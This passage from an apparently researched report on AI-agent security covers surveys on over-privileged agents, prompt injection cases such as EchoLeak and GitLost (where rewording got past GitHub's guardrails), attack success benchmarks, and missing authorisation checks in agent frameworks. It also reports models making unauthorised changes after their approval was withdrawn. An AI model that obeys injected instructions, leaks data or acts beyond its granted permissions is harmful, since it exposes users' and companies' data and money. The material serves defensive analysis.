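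Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but they can be estimated from the overall incident rate of 59%. If p is the share of organisations with over-privileged AI, then 76p + 17(1 − p) = 59, so p is about 0.71. That puts roughly 146 organisations in the over-privileged group and 59 in the other, where the 17% rate represents about ten organisations with incidents. If the sample is treated as random, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two incident rates is about 2.5 to 8. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

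The 71% is very close to the 70% of respondents who said their AI systems had more access than a human in the same role would get, so Teleport may have used that question to form its groups. If it did, an agent with exactly Maria's permissions would count as properly limited, even though Maria has far more access than any one task needs. The ratio would then describe organisations that give AI more access than an employee, and would be weak evidence about inherited permissions.

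The press release, Teleport (2026), says that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher incident rates, but the survey can't establish causation. The same people reported both the access and the incidents, and someone whose AI system has just broken something is more likely to conclude that it had too much access. Organisations that use AI heavily may also give it more access and have more opportunities for accidents. A good security team may both limit access and prevent incidents in other ways.

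Other comparisons in the survey show the same problem. Organisations confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Teleport leaves the cause open here, saying that feeling secure is different from being secure, "regardless of the causal mechanism". The rate was 84% for financial services companies and 40% for retailers, a gap Teleport attributes to financial companies being further along in adopting AI. The same explanation could apply to over-privileged systems.

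Heavy use probably can't account for the whole gap, though. Suppose that access had no effect, and that 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users had incidents. To produce rates of 76% and 17%, heavy users would have to make up 94% of the over-privileged group and 10% of the other group. Few characteristics of a company are so closely tied to how it sets permissions. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS also show how excess access leads to harm. Limiting access very likely does reduce incidents, but a 4.5-fold reduction isn't a safe assumption for planning.

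In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, security chiefs who had adopted more AI controls, such as prompt-injection detection, were far less likely to report serious harm from AI vulnerabilities, leaked data or unapproved AI use. This correlation has the same weakness as Teleport's, because companies that buy one good control tend to have others.

### What security staff report

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit sponsored, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 79% said that agents create new access pathways that are hard to monitor. 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

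These answers are evidence that over-permissioning is common, but they don't show how large the excess is, since an agent with unnecessary access to one folder and an agent with unnecessary access to the whole payroll system would both count. The respondents also weren't entirely consistent. Although 74% thought that agents often got too much access, 57% had moderate or high confidence in how their organisation scoped agents' identities. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% held both views (74 + 57 − 100).

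1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US companies between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell writes that agents were accessing unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they were accessing roughly twice as much data as they were approved to. But the survey sampled employees, so 41% is the share of respondents, some of whom may work for the same company.

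The "twice as much" figure is weaker than it sounds because it comes from a chart that compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice, such as HR data or internal systems. It therefore doesn't measure volume, and it concerns what agents can reach more than what they have opened. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* changes this to a claim that agents "touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had signed off on". Atwell acknowledges that poor visibility leaves everyone with only a best guess about what agents access.

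The share of respondents reporting actual incidents ranges from about a fifth to nearly all. In SailPoint's (2025) survey of 353 people with enterprise security responsibilities, 80% of companies said that their agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems or resources. SailPoint sells identity software, and the survey dates from May 2025, when companies were using earlier models. Mitchell (2026), in *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk*, reports a survey by the network security company ExtraHop in which 85% had experienced an AI-caused incident or near miss. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by the data-protection company Rubrik, reports the highest figure, 98%.

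| Survey | Respondents | What counts as an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach targeting an AI model or application | Over 20% |
| Atwell, 2026 | 1,000 US employees | An incident or breach from over-privileged non-human identities | 27% |
| Teleport, December 2025 | 205 infrastructure security leaders | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
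| SailPoint, 2025 | 353 people with security responsibilities | An unintended action by an agent | 80% |
| Mitchell, on ExtraHop, 2026 | More than 1,800 security and IT leaders | An incident, data exposure or near miss caused by an AI system | 85% |
| Economist Enterprise, 2026 | Organisations in its research | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

The estimates differ largely because their definitions differ. An agent that renames the wrong file has taken an unintended action but hasn't caused a breach. Atwell's 27% covers all non-human identities, including service accounts and keys unrelated to agents. These surveys can't be combined into a trend, and the jump from SailPoint's 80% to 98% a year later isn't evidence that incidents have become more common.

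IBM's figure of "more than 20%" needs the most care because it is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach. The rate among all companies is presumably lower. The Ponemon Institute, which conducts the study for IBM, covered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The most common causes were two familiar ones, compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. In the previous edition, IBM (2025), 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications. The increase may be partly because more companies now have AI systems to attack.

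IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. That figure is less damning given that 60% of all organisations in the study had no access controls on AI models and data.

If the two figures use the same definition, and a fifth of the organisations had an AI-related breach, the rates are:

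- without access controls: 0.20 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60, or about 31%
- with access controls: 0.20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 4%

This ratio is larger than Teleport's, but it is based on only about ten breached organisations that had controls. Hindsight may also have affected the answers, because a company that has just had an AI-related breach is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. IBM sells security software and services, including products for protecting AI data.

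### What a direct measurement would need

Researchers worked out how to measure an attack surface before companies had AI agents. In *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), Manadhata and Wing define it as the resources an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out. They divide these into three kinds:

- **Entry and exit points:** the functions through which data comes in or goes out. For Maria's agent, these include the function that reads incoming mail and the one that updates a customer record.
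- **Channels:** the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network port or the link to an MCP server.
- **Untrusted data items:** stored data through which an attacker can pass something in or out indirectly, such as the report in Maria's file store.

Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a function, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights needed to call it. Adding up the ratios gives a total for each kind of resource:

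attack surface = (Σ damage ÷ effort for entry and exit points, Σ damage ÷ effort for channels, Σ damage ÷ effort for data items)

Manadhata and Wing keep the three totals separate because a system can be better on one and worse on another. The metric doesn't count bugs, so a system with a large attack surface may have no known vulnerabilities.

An example with invented weights shows how an agent could change the first total. The customer database has one function for reading a record, with a damage potential of 2, and another for editing a record, with a damage potential of 4. An attacker needs an employee login to call either function, which counts as an effort of 4. The total is 2/4 + 4/4 = 1.5.

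The company then connects an agent that reads outside mail and can call both functions. If sending an email counts as an effort of 1, the new route adds 2/1 + 4/1 = 6, which brings the total to 7.5, an increase of 400%. But if the model resists most injected instructions, an attacker may need many attempts and some skill. With an effort of 8, the same connection with the same permissions adds only 2/8 + 4/8 = 0.75, an increase of 50%.

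A credible percentage for attack-surface growth would need to include the attacker's effort, measured by repeatedly attacking the agent as the company has set it up. That effort can't be worked out from access rights alone, because the attacker uses the agent's rights and only has to influence the model. The measurement would also have to cover chains of tools, since an agent can combine functions that a simple sum counts separately.

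The other inputs are easier to get. Before connecting an agent, a company could list which functions and records outsiders can affect, and through which channels. It could repeat this afterwards and check the agent's logs to see which permissions each task used. Oso and Cyera have shown that collecting this kind of data is possible for millions of human users.

A company could also test Teleport's claim directly by choosing half of its agents at random, limiting their access to what their tasks need, and comparing the number of incidents in the two halves over the following months.

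## Prompt injection: how outsiders' text directs an agent's permissions

The effort it takes to attack an agent by prompt injection depends largely on how easily outside text can steer the model.

### From a paragraph in a report to an email

Suppose that Maria's report came from a customer, and that her agent can send mail as well as edit records.

1. Someone outside the company adds a paragraph to the report, perhaps in white type on a white page. It tells any AI system that processes the file to email a list of customer contacts to an outside address.
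2. Maria types "update the customer record from this report". The agent software fetches the file with her credential and adds its text to the model's input, after her sentence.
3. The model processes her sentence and the report as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. It writes the tool call Maria wanted, followed by others that look up the contacts and email them.
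4. The software attaches Maria's credential to every call, because it can't tell which ones she wanted.
5. The database and the mail system check the credential, find that Maria may read contacts and send mail, and carry out the calls.

The agent's reply may mention only the new billing address, giving Maria no reason to look further. The log lists her as the sender of the email.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example in which an email hides the instruction. It says the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

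### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could write part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database works out what the command is before it handles the text.

Language models have no equivalent step. The company's standing instructions, Maria's sentence and the report all arrive in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each next token is. Special markers show where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. But this training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the report, and no separate mechanism stops the report's text from influencing the next tool call. According to SuperAlign,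 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned for this reason that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model.

A model that ignored every instruction in its data would also be much less useful. If Maria asks an agent to complete a supplier's form, she wants it to follow its directions. A coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write their instructions to look as though they serve it.

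### From Bing Chat to GitHub

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named this attack "indirect prompt injection" to distinguish it from a user typing hostile instructions into a chatbot. Text the researchers hid in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to extract personal details from its user. Bing Chat could do little except search and talk, so the attack had to work through the conversation. The researchers also built a mock email assistant and showed that an injected message could make it forward that message to other people.

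By 2025 assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot could answer questions using an employee's mail and documents. In a case known as EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Labs sent an email to a Copilot user. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The user's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the email's sender without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

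The GitLost case of July 2026 involved GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe an automated job in plain English for an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot to carry out. Levi's *GitLost*, a report from the security company Noma, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue (a post reporting a bug or requesting a change). The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

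Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, and the workflow started. The agent fetched the README file, which normally describes a project, from the public repository and a private one. It then posted the contents of both files in a public comment.

The attack used no stolen credentials and, by Levi's account, required no coding skill. An outsider would have needed only a free GitHub account to open the issue. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi tried variations until a small change of wording led the model to rework its answer instead of refusing. Like the file name in Hardy's story, the issue directed a program to a target that the program could legitimately access but the issue's author could not.

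GitLost was a demonstration, and the published run used Noma's own account. Two months later, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were no confirmed reports of exploitation. Noma, which sells security products for agents, told GitHub about the problem before publishing, according to IT Magazine's *GitLost*.

A team can prevent the leak described in The Next Web's *GitLost* by restricting the workflow to the repository whose issues it answers, so that a hijacked agent has only public files to post. Noma's advice, as listed by IT Magazine, includes minimal permissions and limits on what an agent may post publicly. *GitLost* also reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw, which may be true of the model.

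The route was already known from a similar attack through GitHub's MCP server in May 2025. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits that attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. Both agents had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

The most useful public figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. It built a benchmark with help from model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark has 37 scenarios based on public contests in which people tried to hijack leading models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the contest attacks, choosing ones that transferred well from one model to another. The attacks are designed to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting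 files or sending money.

Anthropic reports that a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests. The comparison may not be exact, because Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

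The attack success rate varied widely by type of task. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Tool use is the closest of the three to Maria's arrangement.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the company says it funds independently, covers newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts the probability of compromise across 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models slightly higher. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had the worst result at 94.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, UA.News reports only how often the model cheated on its tasks (0.8%), which is a different risk.

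Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Companies often use cheaper models for repetitive work, and these can be less resistant to injection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces.

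### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Gray Swan's benchmark tests each model against fixed attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly for use against other models. A real attacker can change the wording after each failure, as Levi did. An adaptive attack automates this with a program that proposes text, checks how the model responds, keeps whatever came closest to working and tries again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety training). Most of them had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tailored new attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate for old attacks may therefore show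 only that nobody has yet tried hard to beat the defence.

Anthropic makes the same point about fixed tests and reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking, which means they reason before acting. Probes are additional software that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

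| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 followed 0.4% of the fixed attacks but 91% of those from the stronger Shade attacker. It did better than both Fable models against the earlier attacker and worse than both against the stronger one. A company's choice of model might therefore depend on which test it used.

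Fable 5.1's results include many answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters can pass requests to it when they detect that hacking may be involved. With the stronger Shade, the filters passed on about 64% of requests, including every successful attack. This implies that Opus 4.8 followed about 89% of the attacks it received (56.87 ÷ 64). None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack.

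This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filters may have removed the requests most likely to contain an effective attack. Gray Swan also trained Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so Shade wasn't fully adapted to Fable 5.1. In any case, a customer gets the whole service, including the older model.

In other ways the test was very generous to the attacker, which practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for scoring. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that each attempt increases the risk of detection. This argument is good when the target is a private agent like Maria's, but weaker when it is a widely available product, because an attacker can set up a copy and practise unseen. Levi, for example, could refine the GitLost issue in Noma's own account for as long as he liked.

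### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance exceeds 50% after 69 attempts. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so an agent that resists 99% of attacks could still be a practical target.

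The formula assumes that one attempt's result says nothing about the next, which is often false. Consider two ways in which attacks on 100 companies could have an average success rate of 1%:

- Every company's agent has a 1% chance of following each attack. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker should have hijacked about 63 of them.
- One company's agent follows every attack and the other 99 follow none. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker has still hijacked only one.

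Real systems fall in between. Whenever some targets are easier than others, the formula overestimates how many an attacker will eventually hijack. The table uses published results to show the size of this error. The first row uses VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The other rows use Anthropic's figures, and those for coding come from tests with the earlier version of Shade. All the figures are for results without probes.

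| Model and task | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios hijacked, by the formula | Scenarios hijacked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Fable 5.1, browser use | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

In the browser test, Fable 5.1 followed 29 of 1,100 attacks, but all 29 were in 10 of the 110 scenarios. Where one attack worked, others tended to work too. The average rate doesn't show this, and a company can't easily tell whether its own agent resembles one of those 10 scenarios.

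Attempts can also affect one another in ways that help the attacker. Suppose the first 50 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from them to raise the chance to 5% for each of the next 50. The probability of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 95%. However, a company that notices the early failures can block the sender before the cumulative probability rises much.

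When an attacker sends one email to a thousand companies, many of those companies use the same model, so the results may be correlated: most of the agents might ignore the email, or most might follow its instructions. An average success rate of 1% is therefore little help in estimating the chance that most of them follow it at once.

### Will better models remove the problem?

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 followed 17.8% of single prompt injection attempts in graphical computer use. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which tabulates results from Anthropic's April system card, gives a rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, about one-fortieth of Opus 4.6's rate. By September, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07% on Anthropic's test of the same kind of task, where two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

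Results for browser use improved almost as fast. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80% of scenarios and against Mythos Preview in one of 148. The Decoder later reported that Opus 5 had resisted attacks in all 129 of its browser scenarios. After this much progress within the year, the figures for early 2026 are out of date for current models.

But some of the gains shrink when the tests change. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Opus 5 had earlier earned a perfect browser score, but in Anthropic's September browser test, which used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, it followed at least one attack in 7 of 110 scenarios when the safeguards were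 off.

None of the attacks in that browser test succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. These safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past the probes, the classifier and the model. Much of a customer's protection may therefore come from software around the model, and a company that runs a downloaded model has to supply that software itself. The probes were less effective against the stronger Shade in coding. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

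OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder. Measured hijack rates have fallen sharply for companies that use the best models with their safeguards on, but no developer has shown that the rates will stay near zero against an attacker who keeps adapting.

Even a low success rate can lead to hijacks if there are enough attacks. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, as they did against Fable 5.1, a company whose agents read 10,000 attacks as good as Gray Swan's in a year should expect about ten hijacks. Hijacked agents that could only sort mail into folders would misfile some messages, but a single hijacked agent with Maria's access could expose the customer database.

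## Missing authorisation checks between the model and its tools

Prompt injection can change or send data only if the agent software carries out the calls that a hijacked model writes. By default, most agent software carries out any call that names an available tool and has valid arguments. Anyone who can steer the model can then do whatever the tool and the account behind it allow.

### Three checks on one payout

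Suppose a shop has an agent that reads its email and manages its account with a payment company. The payment company sends the shop's takings to a bank account, called the payout account. An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine update from the finance department, and the model writes this tool call:

`update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")`

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, uses this call to show how checks that people often confuse give different results.

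| Check | What it compares | Result for the attacker's call |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | The tool's name with the list of tools the agent may use | Passes, because the shop gave the agent this tool |
| Schema validation | The arguments with the types and formats the tool accepts | Passes, because the account number has a valid form |
| Per-call authorisation | The argument values with what the shop allows | Fails, because the shop's only approved account is acct_MERCHANT_001 |

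The payment company may not catch the call either, because it arrives with the shop's own credential and the shop is allowed to change its payout account.

Per-call authorisation applies an old rule that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, under which a system should check every access to every object. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes low-risk reads as well as writes among the calls that need authorisation. If Maria asked about customer 4417, a call that fetches customer 4418's record may be as unauthorised as one that changes it.

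### What common frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes messages between the model and the tools. Mellafe Zuvic searched the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for per-call authorisation, a check on argument values before a tool runs. None of the three had it, though all had capability gating by default, which limits the tools an agent can call.

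LangChain looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and raises no security alert. With the Stripe toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, a developer can limit the agent to certain actions and give it a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and payment reference exactly as the model wrote them.

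To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed the payout call into LangChain's standard code with a mock payment system attached, and the account changed. A similar test worked on LlamaIndex. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

The frameworks' developers could fairly answer that LangChain can't determine which bank accounts a shop trusts. Mellafe Zuvic reports defaults that leave this check to whoever builds the agent, and doesn't claim to have found vulnerabilities. Still, a framework could block a payment tool until the agent's developer supplied a policy for it.

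LangChain offers an optional component for this purpose. Its documentation page *human in the loop* describes how a developer can list tools that should pause until a person approves the call. Any tool not on the list runs without a pause. Since version 1.3.3, the developer can also write a condition that decides whether to pause based on the argument values. LangChain checks the condition again after the reviewer has answered, and if it no longer requires a review, the tool runs even when the reviewer has rejected the call.

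Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two frameworks. They found nothing in any of the three that would stop a hijacked agent's calls by default, and noted that none claims to be an authorisation system. They work for a company that sells such a system, but anyone can check the code they examined.

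They rated MCP slightly better because it ties each token to a single server, so a token stolen from one server is useless at another. A hijacked agent can still misuse a valid token at the right server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, requires servers to validate inputs and implement "proper access controls", but leaves the details to the server's developer. A payment server could meet that requirement by confirming that the credential belongs to the shop, and it would then accept the attacker's call.

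### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which each read injected text that presented an unauthorised action as a step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at 18.9%. None of these attempts was a breach, because they took place in a sandbox, a closed test environment that no real money or data could leave. An authorisation check on the tool call could have stopped any of them.

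The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action in every trial, GLM-5.2 in 8.7% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. The wording of the injection also mattered. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large followed 2.7% of crude injections but 45.9% of those that presented the same action as part of the task.

Results for one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the action in 52% of trials in English and 4% in Spanish. But it attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials of a Spanish-language payment scenario, so a company that had seen only the 4% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

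Some of the 27 models are old, and the best current ones did much better in Gray Swan's tests. The 27-model test is more relevant to companies that use small, cheap models to process large volumes of email or support tickets. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by cost and had no data on who uses them, so the test doesn't show how many companies do this.

### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each call with a policy written by the company, and no language model takes part in the decision. A call has to pass these stages in order:

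1. **Tool scope.** The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate denies calls to unlisted tools, including misspelt versions of listed ones.
2. **Allowed values.** Each restricted argument must have a value from an approved list. The attacker's payout call fails here.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency key.** This is a label for one intended operation, which lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the policy requires a key for a tool, trusted software outside the model must supply it.
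5. **Default deny.** The tool runs only if the call has passed every earlier stage. If ScopeGate itself hits an error, it denies the call.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways to bypass the checks, such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, arguments of the wrong type and strange amounts. None got an unauthorised call through the final version of the checks.

An earlier version of ScopeGate failed when the amount was NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results. It checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, but any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passed the check. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range. The bug shows why default deny has to apply inside each stage as well as at the end, because a rule that lists reasons to refuse will let through any value its author didn't think of.

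In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw ScopeGate's reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate blocked, and 2 harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. The other 9 calls were malformed. ScopeGate denied none of the 10 legitimate requests in a separate set.

These are small numbers from one author, who built both the control and the tests and used only mock payments. If the 29 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, seeing no successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. For the 10 legitimate requests, the true rate of false denials could be as high as 26%. False denials matter because a company whose agent keeps failing at ordinary work may loosen the policy or switch it off.

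*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a similar control against more attackers, with a $5,000 bounty. People manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The control's effectiveness therefore depended heavily on the policy, and it did little to stop attackers when the policy was permissive. It took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, which few users would notice.

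Some policies are also much harder to write than others. A shop can list its own bank accounts, but Maria's company can't list every correct billing address in advance, because she is asking the agent to enter a new one. ScopeGate could confine the agent to record 4417 and still let it write a false address there. The money ceiling, as published, applies to each call separately, so several refunds just below it could add up to a large loss.

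Other harmful calls look acceptable unless the steps before them are known. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then sends to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a rule would have to track where the file's contents came from to catch the problem.

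### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

ScopeGate works only if the model can't influence the policy. The attacker's email can change the account number in the call, but not the approved list that ScopeGate compares it with. If the model had written the list, the same email could have added the attacker's account to it, and the payout would have gone through.

Model output can also influence the policy indirectly. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads suppliers' emails and enters their bank details in a database. If ScopeGate loads its approved accounts from that database, an attacker only has to fool the second agent. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out model output at every stage, including when someone first writes the policy, and requires the policy to stay unchanged during a conversation.

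That standard is hard to meet now that many companies use AI to write configuration files. Even if a model wrote the list of approved accounts, a person who checked each one against a signed contract would probably provide much of the same protection. But the Australian Signals Directorate guidance is right that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

Keeping the policy separate also means that it doesn't matter why the model wrote a bad call. For example, someone might have tampered with the model before the company downloaded it, so that a certain phrase triggers the payout. Such tampering is very hard to detect, but ScopeGate would still deny the call because the account isn't on the list.

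### Permission decisions that go stale

A decision to allow a tool call can be out of date by the time the tool runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then reuse the result. In their hypothetical case, a customer support agent includes another company's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises that component can use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on its saved decisions instead of checking each request again.

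Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security advisories about approvals in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws. In five cases, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. For example, if somebody rewrote a script after a user approved it, OpenClaw would run the new version. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what ran. For example, one OpenClaw prompt left out some of the command's arguments, and Claude Code could apply a user's trust in one folder to commands configured in another.

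Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect when they lose permission. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each of 36 runs per model, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

| Model | Unauthorised changes, no notice | With a notice | With a tool for checking the status |
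|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 nearly always stopped once they received notice of the change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for it. It used the status tool after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5 and 6 for Gemma.

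A more careful model can't always make up for a missing check. When LangChain's optional component pauses for human approval, it later runs the approved call without checking whether the facts have changed, and the model doesn't run again before the call is made. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain made 28 changes this way after the reason for the approval no longer held, but when a check was added, it refused all 28.

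Somebody could withdraw approval after such a check but before the change. Santos-Grueiro's control closes this gap by making the check and the change part of the same database operation. However, if the policy is too broad, the control can refuse changes that nobody would have minded. This happened when an approval applied only to one exact version of a record, because an edit to an unrelated field cancelled the approval.

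### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

When no rule can determine whether a call is authorised, agent software often asks the user. The Model Context Protocol specification says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, and that the user should see the inputs first. In standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that developers can depart from.

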